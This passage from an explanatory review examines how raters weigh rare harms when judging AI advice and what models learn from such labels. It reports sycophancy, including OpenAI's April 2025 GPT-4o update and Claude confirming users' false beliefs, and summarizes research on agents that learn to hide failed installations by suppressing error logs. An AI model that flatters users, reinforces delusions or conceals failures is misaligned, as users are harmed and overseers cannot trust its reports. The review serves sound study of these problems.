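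Training on one set of rankings would therefore reward somewhat different advice than training on the other. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a reason to choose carefully which question to ask raters. It's unknown whether the long-term rankings are better, because nobody checked what happened to the people who had asked for advice. The second question also told raters to consider feasibility and motivation, so it may have changed the criteria as much as the time span. And since every rater answered the questions in the same order, some of the shift could come from looking at the advice a second time.

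The experiment provides almost no evidence about rare harms. Kumar and colleagues excluded posts about self-harm and acute crises, for good reason, and didn't assess whether the advice was safe. Raters asked to imagine someone following advice for months probably picture the most typical course of events. If they imagine the headache patient resting and drinking water for a week, they will most likely imagine the headache going away. To get raters to consider the dangerous case, a developer would have to ask about it specifically, for example by asking what the worst plausible result is and how often it would happen. That question could easily lead raters to exaggerate the danger.

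Asking raters whether the user will be satisfied draws their attention even further from rare harms. *UXBench* (2026) had experienced call-center workers judge whether an AI assistant's reply would satisfy the person who asked. Its analysis of negative feedback found that dissatisfaction came mostly from wordy replies, unfinished tasks and misunderstood requests, rather than from single catastrophic mistakes. Raters who become good at predicting satisfaction will have learned to notice these common problems, but will have had very little practice at noticing catastrophic mistakes.

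### AI models that see odds or histories

AI judges now do much of this work, and they might avoid the problem if they weighed risks more evenly than people do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 AI models and 360 people the same three choices, once with the odds written out and once with a list of past payoffs. Each choice had one version with gains and another with losses.

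| First option | Second option | Average of each |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The lists contained 20 or 100 payoffs. Ge and colleagues correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the option with the better average. A correlation of 1 means the choices rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

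Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, behaved much like the imaginary player. Across all versions of the choices, the correlations for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 0.86 to 1. Those for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the problems resemble ones that psychologists designed to trick people.

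When shown a list of payoffs instead of stated odds, all seven of the leading commercial models moved away from the option with the higher average payoff and toward the human pattern. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Reasoning does not seem to be enough to solve the problem, because nearly all of the open models shifted a great deal, including those trained in mathematical reasoning. The larger open models stayed closer to the option with the higher average than the smaller ones did. A developer who uses an open model as a judge can't assume that it will shift as little as GPT-5.1 did.

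People chose the option with the better average payoff more often when given payoff lists than when given written odds, the opposite of the AI models. The gap in AI models therefore differs from the human one, and a developer can't predict an AI judge's errors from the errors a person would make.

This experiment can't show whether the models gave rare outcomes too much or too little weight. Ge and colleagues fitted prospect-theory curves to the choices. The curve for GPT-5.1 with written odds exaggerates small probabilities, while the curve for another reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, shrinks them. But both models almost always chose the option with the better average, and curves of either shape fit such choices about equally well. Only one of the three problems had an outcome as unlikely as 10%, and both of its options were gambles. The human gap is smallest in problems of that kind.

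The payoff lists also differ from experience as psychologists usually study it. The model is given the whole list at once, so it doesn't have to remember anything or decide when to stop sampling. The closest human equivalent is the group in the Nottingham experiment that had a record of the cards on screen. A model that can add and divide should have little trouble with such a list, which may be why the reasoning models did so well.

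If a harm strikes 1 user in 1,000, a list of 100 outcomes has about a 90% chance of containing no case of it. A judge that averages such a list perfectly will then give the harm no weight. A judge that is worse at arithmetic but vaguely remembers that, for example, headaches can be serious might come closer to the right answer. The best reasoning models show only a small gap between judging from descriptions and judging from experience. This shows that they use the information they are given consistently in either form, but not that they are good at allowing for what is missing from it.

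Two side results matter for developers setting up AI judges. Conversational models often changed their choice when the same two options appeared in reverse order, which the reasoning models rarely did. A judge that compares two answers could make the same mistake, and a developer can check for it by running every comparison in both orders. Most models also came closer to choosing the option with the better average when asked for a one-sentence justification, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them further away again.

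### A hundred rounds of feedback

AI models get something closer to real experience when they choose repeatedly and see a result each time. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Idan Horowitz and Ori Plonsky had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times, and showed them the results of both options after each round. One option always gave 0 points. The other gave 1 point with 90% probability and lost 10 points with 10% probability, an average loss of 0.1 points per round.

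When the risky option usually won 1 point and occasionally lost 10, people took it 71% of the time. The AI models took it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on whether each new prompt repeated the full history. When Horowitz and Plonsky reversed the signs, so that the risky option usually lost 1 point and occasionally won 10, people took it 28% of the time and the models between 14% and 49%. In both cases, both people and models usually chose as if the rare result wouldn't happen.

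The models got there by a cruder route, mostly choosing whichever option had paid more in the last round. Someone who always did this would take the gamble 90% of the time, because it pays more in nine rounds out of ten. GPT-4o mini, with the full history in its prompt, also took it 90% of the time, and 98% of its choices matched the rule, compared with 67% of people's. Right after a loss of 10 points, the models almost always switched to the safe option, then went back to gambling one round later.

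An AI judge with this habit would learn poorly from case reports. If it read about 100 users one after another, its verdict on an answer would depend mainly on what happened to the last user. It would give almost no weight to a serious harm in the 40th report but would reject the answer if the same harm appeared in the 100th. Shuffling the reports and asking again would reveal the problem, though it would take more computation.

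The two AI models Horowitz and Plonsky tested were small and cheap even at the time, and OpenAI and Google have since released several generations of stronger ones. Ge's experiment used newer models, but they are no longer the latest. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current models. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the conversational models suggests that the crude habits may have weakened in the strongest models, but only a new test could confirm this.

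In these experiments, the models chose gambles for themselves, with points at stake, whereas an AI judge decides which of two answers would serve a stranger better. When it compares the two headache answers, the judge also usually gets neither odds nor a list of outcomes. It has to rely on what it learned in training, which is mostly written description. That may include the actual rate of brain haemorrhage, so the judge could well know more than a typical rater. But it will also include many news stories and case reports about the rare headaches that turned out to be serious, and very few accounts of headaches that went away, because people seldom write those down. Nobody knows whether this makes an AI judge too cautious or too relaxed, and the effect may vary with the disease.

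Developers could instead give an AI judge what users write afterwards, but two related studies of sports fans suggest that this would lose some information. The fans rated their day from 0 to 10 and explained the rating in their own words, and an AI model then tried to guess the rating from the explanation. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a fan who gave the day a 10 but, when asked why, wrote about long queues and expensive parking. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) concludes that better prompts and newer models won't close the remaining gap between the guesses and the actual ratings, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

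A judge can recognize a medical emergency from a few sentences more easily than an enjoyable afternoon, and a user who ended up in hospital would presumably mention it. The judge would be likely to miss milder harms, such as a worry that lasted for weeks or a treatment that started a month late. Deaths could also be missed, because a user who has died can't report what happened.

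## Do users judge AI advice differently after acting on it?

Users rate AI advice poorly when they have acted on it, regretted it and blamed the AI, but harm doesn't always lead to regret. People who have adopted a false belief from a chatbot tend to stay pleased with the conversation, and some harms are too small or too slow for a user to notice. The evidence comes from users' ratings of Claude and from three trials that followed people for up to seven weeks. None of it compares a person's rating of an answer at the end of the conversation with their rating of the same answer once they know the outcome.

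### Ratings of risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* used two samples of conversations with Claude. The first had 1.5 million ordinary conversations from a single week in December 2025. The second had 563,612 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025.

A cheaper model first filtered out conversations with no apparent relevance. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged whether, in each remaining conversation, the user was at risk of coming to believe something false, letting Claude decide what was right or wrong, or letting it make a personal decision. For example, Claude might confirm that a partner is a narcissist after hearing one side of a quarrel, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. Severe risks were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 ordinary conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments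 and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of the rated conversations. This is how the risky ones compared with that average:

| What was at risk | Ratings when the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings when the user showed signs that it had happened | Did those signs have to include regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average | no |
| Moral judgments | above average | well below average | yes |
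| Actions | above average | well below average | yes |

Users liked risky conversations more than ordinary ones, at least when they pressed the button. But many of these conversations may have done no harm, and some of what the researchers class as risky is what a tired person wants from an adviser. In a separate test with invented conversations, a user who was behind on a report and hadn't eaten by one o'clock asked the AI to decide what to do next. The answer classed as disempowering told the user to stop, eat something, and then work for 45 minutes. The answer classed as safe gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. A user who preferred the first answer would not obviously be making a mistake.

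Timing could also account for part of the difference, because the comparison pools all the months. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. If every risky conversation had come from June to October 2025, about 83% would have received a thumbs up even if users had rated them like other conversations from those months. That is 3 points above the overall average. Timing can't explain the low ratings in the table, however, because conversations with signs of harm also became more common in the later months, when ratings were higher.

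### Regret in the same conversation

Much of the pattern of low ratings comes from how actions and moral judgments were defined, although it looks like users changing their minds after living with the advice, and Anthropic describes it as a reversal. An action counted only if the user said in the conversation that they had done something because of Claude and that they regretted it or felt it didn't reflect their own judgment. The same two conditions applied to moral judgments. A user who writes that Claude's message has ruined a friendship is unlikely to press thumbs up.

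In an invented example, 100 people send a message Claude wrote for them. Seventy are glad they did and never mention it again. Twenty regret it and tell a friend. Ten go back to the same conversation and complain. Only those ten would be counted, and their ratings would be low however the other 90 felt. The low ratings therefore can't show how often people regret acting on Claude's advice.

The regretted cases are also few. In the December sample, regretted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of 1.5 million, and regretted moral judgments appeared in none. The rated conversations must include some regretted moral judgments, since these have an average rating, but presumably not many. Privacy rules also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a user who complained in a new chat a week later.

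When users return to a conversation to complain about what happened, they also tend to give a thumbs-down. So a developer who collected ratings later would probably pick up at least the harms that users notice and blame on the AI.

### False beliefs that still earn a thumbs up

This objection largely doesn't apply to the result for beliefs, because users could count as misled without regretting anything. They only had to make clear that what Claude told them had given them a false belief or strengthened one. The ratings from these users stayed above average.

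Experience with a chatbot's advice may not correct bad labels. Players in a laboratory gamble see each loss immediately, and some people in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues learned the right answers. But a chatbot user has to notice that something has gone wrong and then trace it to the advice, and a false belief can make both harder.

In some conversations from the December sample, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or the police were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then treated technical glitches and coincidences as further proof. In a group of about 50 conversations, users who had adopted various false beliefs ended relationships, sent angry messages or lost money, and most of them kept believing afterwards. Someone who cuts off their family because they think the family is spying on them may see a worried phone call from a sister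 as more spying.

Nobody has shown that the people who lost money or relationships gave Claude a thumbs up. A user who only said "I'm convinced now" could count as misled, so many of the high ratings may come from people who hadn't suffered any consequences yet. The 50 or so conversations with visible losses come from the ordinary sample, not the rated one. Some of those users would probably have given a thumbs up, since most still believed what Claude had told them.

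The same difficulty can arise without any delusion. Suppose a user with a dangerous headache follows a chatbot's advice to rest and reaches hospital a day late. They will know that they were seriously ill, but they may not know that the delay mattered or that another answer would have sent them in sooner. Psychologists would call this partial feedback. The user might rate the advice as reasonable and blame bad luck for the outcome. A hindsight rating depends on what the user believes caused the outcome, and sometimes that belief came from the chatbot.

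### Two to three weeks after the advice

A trial can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone how things went, including people who would never press a feedback button. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered more questions two to three weeks later.

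Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also gave suggestions. People with serious problems were not much warier. Of those who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse, on average, than people who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups were level, with an estimated difference of −0.02 (margin −0.07 to 0.04). One unit on this scale is roughly the typical spread between people, so any lasting advantage from discussing a problem was probably tiny.

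Yet when Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it rated it about one point higher out of five than those who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved more. But both findings were equally true of people who had followed tips about their hobbies. Perhaps following almost any suggestion does people some good. Or perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better anyway, in which case their hindsight ratings reflect that readiness more than the effect of the advice.

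Every participant in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. People reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The well-being score combined 90 questions on topics from sleep to work, so it could easily miss a real improvement in the one thing a person had asked about. Someone who fixes a sore knee may not score much higher on a scale that also covers their job.

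### Did first impressions predict anything?

Immediately after the conversation, people also rated how concrete, safe, surprising and valuable the advice was, and how likely they were to follow it. Developers collect ratings like these, so it would be useful to know what they predict.

The ratings predicted behavior to some extent. With each extra point of intention, the odds that a person later reported following the advice were about 1.9 times as high, and with each extra point of surprise, about 1.1 times as high. Ratings of value, safety and concreteness added no detectable predictive power. The value ratings may still be informative, because people who found the advice valuable probably also intended to follow it, and the analysis would attribute that overlap to intention.

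A developer who trains on immediate ratings also needs to know whether people who rated the advice highly were better off a few weeks later. The main analyses by Luettgau and colleagues compare first impressions with what people did, not with how they felt at the follow-up. The same people rated the advice and later reported how they felt, so the researchers could presumably check for a link. But a link wouldn't prove that the ratings identified good advice, because cheerful people may rate everything highly.

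*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that compared raters' preferences with real results. The researchers started with a simple chatbot that sent people fixed messages about their food diaries, and used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to reword the messages. Twenty crowd workers compared the two versions. They preferred the new wording about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time.

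Next, 81 people completed seven weeks with one of three chatbots. One sent the fixed messages, another sent the reworded ones, and the third added AI counselling for problems such as eating under stress. The rewording made no detectable difference to people's diets, moods or chatbot use. The counselling group used their chatbot on more days than the fixed-message group, but it also invited them to a counselling session every Friday. One of the 18 diet comparisons was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

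With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The crowd workers had also judged only the wording, and there is no strong reason to expect friendlier wording to make anyone eat less salt, though Li and colleagues had hoped it would at least keep people interested. Still, the crowd workers' choices are the same kind of data used to train reward models, and a reward model trained on them would have learned to score the new messages higher. One user in the trial noticed a problem that a quick comparison could miss. The counselling model had suggested that snacking can be a way to fuel your body, which the user thought might encourage unhealthy habits.

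Both trials used models now several generations old, and a stronger model might well give more helpful advice. Better advice alone would not make first impressions a better guide to which advice helps.

### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

Flattery is an obvious place to look for differences between immediate ratings and later effects. An AI model that agrees with its users too readily is called sycophantic. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. They asked some to have 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that supported whatever the user thought. Others talked to a version that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, and a control group had no conversations.

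The researchers picked topics where agreeing with the user could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship, refuse to help someone or go without sleep. After each conversation, people who used the flattering version found it more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. They also felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice.

Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering AI, while their other ratings stayed flat or slipped slightly. Because they rated a new conversation each time, the published ratings don't show what someone who ended a friendship on the AI's advice in the first week thought of that advice in the third.

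Their satisfaction with their real social lives was lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people as before, but they seem to have enjoyed that time less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood so easily by the AI made ordinary company seem less satisfying by comparison.

No user could have detected a drop of 0.19 points, because they would need to know how satisfied they would have been after three weeks with a neutral chatbot. The harm appears only when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, so asking each user for a hindsight rating would not have revealed it. The difference is small and on a secondary measure, and another study might not find it. If it is real, people preferred the version that left them slightly worse off.

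In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that unintentionally made the model sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

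OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

The checks before release had the same weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because of the users' response. In a shorter post a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

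This is a very direct example of immediate approval shaping a released model, but it isn't a clean experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and never published a version of the update with only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

A test in *Who's in Charge?* shows that approval doesn't have to have this effect. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and sampled 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. That model was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, not directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Selecting answers this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. So a developer can avoid rewarding such answers strongly, but this reward model didn't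 discourage them either. The AI judge that classified the answers was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

### Rare harms and later ratings

These studies all examine whether people's opinions match what happened to them. None measures whether people gave a rare outcome too much or too little weight, and a change in rating can't show that. A person may rate advice badly after a sensible risk turns out badly, and will probably rate it well after a foolish risk turns out fine. A researcher could tell whether people had misjudged the odds only by knowing the odds and comparing them with the weight people gave them beforehand.

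The advice trial was especially unlikely to reveal anything about rare harms, because its designers tried to prevent them. A second AI model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Luettgau and colleagues later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies had been potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these replies.

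Even without a filter, the trial would have been too small to detect rare serious harm. If advice seriously harmed 1 person in 1,000, that would be about two of the 2,190 people in the follow-up analysis. In every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, about 6% to 8% of people became noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. That is around 150 people, so two more would not have stood out. Anyone who was seriously harmed might also have been among the 5% who never returned.

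Hindsight ratings could fail to correct the headache example even if every user gave a rating and understood exactly what had happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users rate the advice from 0 to 100 a month later. The reassuring answer gets 80 from the 999 people whose headaches went away and 0 from the one who came to serious harm, for an average of 79.92. The answer with the warning signs caused everyone a little worry, so it gets 78, and the reassuring answer still rates higher. In the headache example, the missed case was 10,000 times as bad as the worry. If the worry lowers a rating by 2 points, the missed case should lower it by 20,000, but a user can lower a rating of 80 by only 80 points.

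## What does a model learn from labels that misweigh rare outcomes?

A model that learns from such labels can become too cautious if raters gave the rare outcome too much weight, or too reckless if they never thought of it. Proofs and simulations show how the error passes from labels into behavior. Nobody has shown that this error explains why some language models are cautious or refuse harmless requests, and other causes explain both at least as well.

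### How a wrong weight becomes a wrong value

Suppose a rater compares a bold answer, which has a 1% chance of harming the user, with a cautious one, which avoids the harm but wastes a little of the user's time. The rater counts the wasted time as a loss of 1 unit and the harm as a loss of 50 (all these figures are invented). The bold answer's average loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, so it is the better one. But a rater who reads the odds and follows the 1992 prospect-theory curve treats 1% as about 4%. The bold answer's average loss then seems to be 2 units, so the rater prefers the cautious one.

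To the raters, the two answers differ by 2 − 1 = 1 unit, so about 73% of them pick the cautious answer under the Bradley-Terry formula. An algorithm that assumes raters weigh a 1% chance as 1% must set the harm at 200 units to fit these labels, because 0.01 × 200 − 1 = 1. That is four times as bad as the raters think the harm is.

The mistake gets worse when the model meets the same harm at different odds:

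| Chance of the harm | Average cost | Cost as the raters treat it | Cost according to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 8.5 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 23 | 100 |

The raters exaggerate the harm less as it becomes more likely, but the algorithm keeps exaggerating it because it has built their error into its estimate of how bad the harm is. The trained model would accept a loss of 100 to avoid an even chance of something that the raters would count as a loss of 50 if it were certain. Labels at several different odds would lower the estimate, but a harm that is rare in life will probably appear mostly at low odds in the training data too.

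If the raters never think of the harm, the same arithmetic produces a reckless model. The bold answer seems to them to have no downside, only 27% pick the cautious one, and the algorithm estimates the harm at 0. The model would then ignore even a 50% chance of it. If half the raters think of the harm and exaggerate it while the other half never think of it, the labels split evenly and the algorithm estimates the harm at 100. The two errors cancel only if roughly a quarter of the raters think of the harm, and a developer has no reason to expect that.

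So the direction of the error depends on what raters see. Stated odds would tend to make the model too cautious, at least if raters follow the 1992 curve. A few past cases in which nothing went wrong, or an answer that doesn't bring the danger to mind, would tend to make it too bold.

Exaggerating a rare danger does damage mainly when precautions are burdensome. In the headache example, the reassuring answer has an average loss of 10 units, and the answer with the warning signs has an average loss of 1. A rater who treats the 1-in-1,000 danger as 8 in 1,000 puts the reassuring answer's loss at 80 units and still correctly picks the answer with the warning signs, only more firmly. But suppose the alternative were to send everyone to hospital at once, at a loss of 50 units each. The reassuring answer would then be better on average, but the same rater would choose the hospital.

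The arithmetic also assumes an algorithm that treats probability and harm separately, but an ordinary reward model for text gives each answer a single score. It is therefore likely to learn to reward particular wording, such as a list of warning signs or advice to see a doctor, and to do the same on new questions. Whether a model trained on its scores adds that wording when the danger is one in a million depends on whether the labels ever marked it down in such cases.

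Training can also turn a slight majority among raters into a near-certainty in the model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for the model that best balances the reward against the penalty for departing from the starting model. The formula multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 62% of raters prefer the cautious answer, which makes d about 0.5, and the untrained model writes both answers equally often. With β at 0.1, the trained model would write the cautious answer about 148 times for every bold one. Real training may stop short of that point, but the views of a minority of raters who weighed the danger differently would barely show in the model's answers.

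### Simulated raters and a robot among pedestrians

An algorithm could avoid part of this problem by accounting for the raters' distortion. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested that idea on a simulated robot that moves through corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces full of people. The robot can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because pedestrians react unpredictably, Tung and colleagues ran each action 50 times in each scene and recorded how close the robot came to anyone, how far it made people swerve, how much progress it made, how smoothly it moved and how often it hit someone. They used those 50 results as the odds of the action's possible outcomes.

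The raters were simulated too. They compared pairs of actions, and all of them had the same underlying values. One type weighed each result by its true probability. Two others followed prospect theory, with losses counting 2.25 times as much as equal gains for one type and 3 times as much for the other. To make them exaggerate small probabilities, Tung and colleagues used a curve that Drazen Prelec published in 1998:

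w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

When γ is 1, the curve returns the true probability, and lower values raise small probabilities. For their standard type of rater, Tung and colleagues took γ from values that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to a different curve in 1992. With the value for losses, 0.69, Prelec's curve turns 1% into 5.7%, while the 1992 curve gives 4%. For the stronger type, γ is 0.5, and 1% becomes 12%. Both types therefore exaggerate rare losses more than the participants in the 1992 study did.

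Two algorithms then learned from the comparisons. One treated every rater as weighing probabilities correctly, while the other estimated the rater's values and distortions together. Tung and colleagues tested each algorithm on scenes it hadn't trained on and scored it by its regret, which is how much worse the robot's chosen action is than the one the rater would have chosen.

When raters distorted probabilities, the algorithm that allowed for distortion had substantially lower regret and kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the plain algorithm's regret stayed at a higher level. When raters weighed probabilities correctly, the plain algorithm did better because the other had to estimate extra quantities that didn't help it. A developer who corrects for distortion without checking how the raters behave could therefore make the model worse.

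The experiment reasonably demonstrates that the mismatch matters, but no humans took part, and the successful algorithm used the same family of formulas that had generated the labels. Tung and colleagues also introduced loss aversion and probability weighting together, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from weighting alone. None of the simulated raters gave rare outcomes too little weight, although a γ above 1 would have produced such raters.

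The scoring measures regret by the rater's own distorted view, so a robot scores well if its choices reflect the rater's exaggerated fear of collisions. A developer who wants better decisions than the rater's would combine the values the algorithm recovered with the true probabilities. Tung and colleagues don't report how well that works.

Fifty runs are also too few to estimate the risk of very rare accidents. A collision that happens once in 1,000 runs would usually be missing from the 50, and if it appeared once, its risk would look like 2%, 20 times the true figure.

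Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the weighting curve to train an agent to maximize results as a person with that curve would see them, for example in a treatment plan for pain. Someone has to supply the curve from surveys or earlier experiments, and they leave inferring it from human feedback to later research. The method would suit a developer who regards the curve as part of what the person wants, but not one who regards it as a mistake, because the agent would learn to act on it.

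### Prospect theory without the probabilities

Ethayarajh and colleagues named their well-known method for training language models Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), after the inventors of prospect theory, so one might expect it to deal with rare outcomes. KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs up or thumbs down, so nobody has to compare two answers. In their tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat a popular method that needs comparisons.

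KTO uses prospect theory's value function, which describes how good or bad gains and losses from a reference point feel. It leaves out probability weighting, on the ground that people "do not see the full probability distribution of an LLM". Its gains and losses are changes since before training in how likely the model is to write a given answer, not injuries or money.

That is a sensible simplification for a training formula, but it means KTO can't correct a rater who misjudged a danger, because the thumbs up already reflects the misjudgment. KTO does let developers give undesirable answers more weight, using a multiplier that replaces prospect theory's loss aversion. In its basic form, the multiplier applies to every answer marked undesirable. A developer who raised it so that one serious injury outweighed 999 harmless outcomes would give the same extra weight to every reply marked undesirable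 for being wordy. The multiplier also can't account for an injury if the user never rated the answer.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) point out in *Humanline* that KTO treated people's perception of probability as accurate, and they add a curve that exaggerates extreme outcomes. Here too, the probabilities concern what the model might write, rather than what might happen to someone who follows its advice. Nobody can measure how people perceive the chances of every possible piece of text, so Liu and colleagues assume that people distort those chances in the same way as the odds in money gambles.

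Models usually learn better from answers they have just written than from a fixed collection. With the added curve, a suitable fixed collection worked as well as fresh answers, and training ran up to six times faster. But *Humanline* imitates a human distortion by design, and better test results don't show that raters weigh the consequences of advice along the same curve.

### Raters who see part of what happened

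Raters also have to guess what an AI agent did if it worked out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does to a model whose raters see only part of the record. A rater who sees a log file, for instance, considers what might have happened and judges the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. Standard training treats that judgment as if it were about the actual events, so it favors behavior that looks good on average given the rater's beliefs.

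In one example, an agent's task is to install graphics software on a user's computer. If the installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent used a command that suppresses errors. A rater who finds no message at all can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

The rater's guess about how likely a hidden failure is determines what the agent learns. In an invented example, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 (because the user doesn't know about it) and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure values that log at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. This is better than −5, so training favors hiding the error, even though hiding it makes the outcome worse. The honest log would score higher only if the rater put the chance above 83%.

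A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log, and the rater assumes the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to fill the log with details the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

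They call the hiding "deceptive inflation" and the costly display "overjustification". They also prove that if each event always looks the same to the rater, and training on the rater's judgments leads to behavior that isn't truly the best, that behavior must involve at least one of the two. In one of their mathematical examples, training rewards the agent for hiding bad luck it could not prevent.

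This is a problem for rare harms, because a rare failure usually looks like bad luck. A rater who gives no weight to a hidden failure trains the agent to hide it. Something similar may happen with advice. Raters who assume that an answer would mention any danger would favor a reassuring answer, while raters who assume the worst would favor a long list of disclaimers. Extending the result to advice is an inference, since Lang and colleagues model raters who can't see what the agent did. *RLHS* (2025) draws the same distinction between hidden events during an interaction and later effects that people fail to predict.

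Lang and colleagues find that the gap disappears in one idealized case, where the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and how likely each result is, and reasons perfectly about both. The labels are then right on average even if the rater sees nothing. This supports Dandekar and colleagues' advice to tell raters about an agent's limits, as long as raters weigh the failure rates correctly.

An algorithm that knows what the raters believe can sometimes correct for errors in their labels. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training never found the best behavior, but training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases, one of which they attributed to luck. But some information is missing from the labels. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the algorithm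 cannot learn from any number of labels how much the rater would mind this.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler fix for cases where the raters' only limitation is that they see just part of what happened. The developer trains the reward model only on what the rater saw, so that it can't learn to link the rater's approval to events the rater didn't know about. This helps less with written advice, because nobody has a record of the consequences when the rater gives the label.

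### Are trained models more averse to risk?

If raters who read about dangers exaggerate them, RLHF might make language models averse to risk, and some evidence is consistent with this. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five standard tests of risk-taking, such as asking how much of $10 they would stake on a gamble. The models varied a great deal, but those with better ethics scores tended to be more cautious. The researchers then trained five models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its willingness to take risks.

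The largest shift came in Mistral 7B, which had received little such training before. In an earlier version of the research, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), most of the original model's answers described it as neutral toward risk. After training on all three kinds of example, 98% of its answers described it as risk-averse. It also invested less, even when instructed to love risk.

Raters' probability weighting can't explain that change. The extra training used 178 ready-made examples, and the models learned by imitating the good answers, so no rater compared a risky option with a safe one. Perhaps a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests becomes more cautious in general, including about money. The gambles were also unsuited to detecting whether a model misweighs rare outcomes, because neither included one. One gave a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two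 and a half times as much, and the other offered a choice among even-odds bets.

Other researchers found a smaller effect. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six models a 13-question test that financial planners use, on which higher scores mean more tolerance for risk. Two of the models came in a version before and a version after training to follow instructions:

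| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt that urged boldness | Prompt that urged caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
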